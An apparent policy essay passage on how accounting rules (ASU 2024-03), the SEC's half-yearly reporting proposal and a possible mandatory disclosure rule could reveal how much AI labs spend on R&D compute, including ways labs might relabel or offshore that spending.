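ASU 2024-03, the US accounting rule on breaking down expenses, may help show how much labs that rent their chips spend on compute, even though it has no category for cloud rent. Companies must describe in words what makes up the remainder of each expense line, according to edgar.tools' *Recently Issued Accounting Standards*. Suppose a lab reports R&D expense of $20 billion, including $5 billion for pay and $3 billion for depreciation. If it describes the remaining $12 billion as mainly cloud services, its R&D compute is probably between $6 billion and $15 billion.

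That range is wide, and Deloitte notes that companies may use estimates and leave out immaterial items. The rule covers companies that file accounts with the SEC, so it will apply to Anthropic, and to OpenAI once it files to list. It takes effect for annual periods starting after December 15, 2026, and extends to interim reports a year later, according to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*. A company that uses calendar years will publish its first annual breakdown in early 2028.

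By then, interim reports may be less frequent. On November 24, 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the SEC's plan for half-yearly reports as a proposal. A company would choose its schedule once a year and could not change it midyear, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The half-yearly report would contain the same information as a quarterly one, and larger companies would have to file it within 40 days of the end of the half-year. Nasdaq's rules currently require quarterly figures, and the SEC's proposal does not change them.

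Under half-yearly reporting, a company that uses calendar years would not have to disclose a contract signed in July until its annual report came out around the end of February, rather than in early November. Some information would disappear altogether. Readers could calculate Microsoft's loss on OpenAI for July to September 2025 by comparing its three-month and six-month figures, but a half-yearly report would have shown only the six-month gain.

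SEC Chair Paul Atkins argues in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that giving companies the choice to report half-yearly would reduce the burden of being public and might encourage more of them to list. If it persuaded a private lab to list, outsiders would gain far more information than they lost from the missing quarters. The statement also mentions a wider review of what companies must disclose, which could matter more than the schedule if it shortened the notes on leases and commitments. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups of investment professionals, including the CFA Institute, warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps. A group of Wharton professors concluded that the proposal overstates its benefits and understates its harms.

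### Should labs have to report R&D compute spending?

Outsiders now have to estimate how much large AI developers spend on compute. A government could require each of these developers to report its total compute cost once a year, divided into R&D, serving customers and other uses. The regulator would then know which companies to inspect and could see whether investment in new models was speeding up. It could also enforce a spending trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes related reports on how data centers are used.

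Labs could object that the figure is a trade secret, since rivals might use it to judge how soon a new model was coming. But a yearly total reveals little about any single model, and MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Readers of Anthropic's prospectus can already estimate its figure fairly closely. The objection is stronger for quarterly figures and for private labs, which could report to the regulator confidentially. New York already plans to collect some risk assessments confidentially.

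Reporting should cost developers little. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and all of them must already divide their costs in some way to prepare accounts. Agreeing on one method for dividing the cost of shared chips is harder, because two reasonable methods can give very different R&D figures for the same lab.

A more serious problem is that a lab could relabel training as customer service or as something unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues treat a claim to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulation as a warning sign because the amount is implausible, but a less extreme claim would be harder to challenge.

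If a lab had to report its total costs as well as its R&D costs, the regulator could compare the total with suppliers' bills, and any cost removed from R&D would have to appear somewhere else. Investors would also discourage relabeling. If a lab with revenue of $20 billion and $4 billion in costs for serving customers moved $2 billion of training into that line, its gross margin would fall from 80% to 70%, and the business would look less profitable. This pressure works only if the lab must divide its costs the same way in its audited accounts, and it would not affect a state project with no investors.

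A lab could also move its training abroad. A rule that covered only data centers inside one country would miss that spending, just as Chinese capex figures omit much of the computing that Chinese companies rent overseas. The law could require any developer that sells in the country to report spending for its entire corporate group worldwide. This requirement would not cover a developer that sold nothing there and bought its chips elsewhere, so other governments would have to collect the same figures and share them.

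Even an accurate figure would not show how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limits. A spending report could therefore help a regulator choose which labs to examine, but the regulator would still need to test the labs' models.
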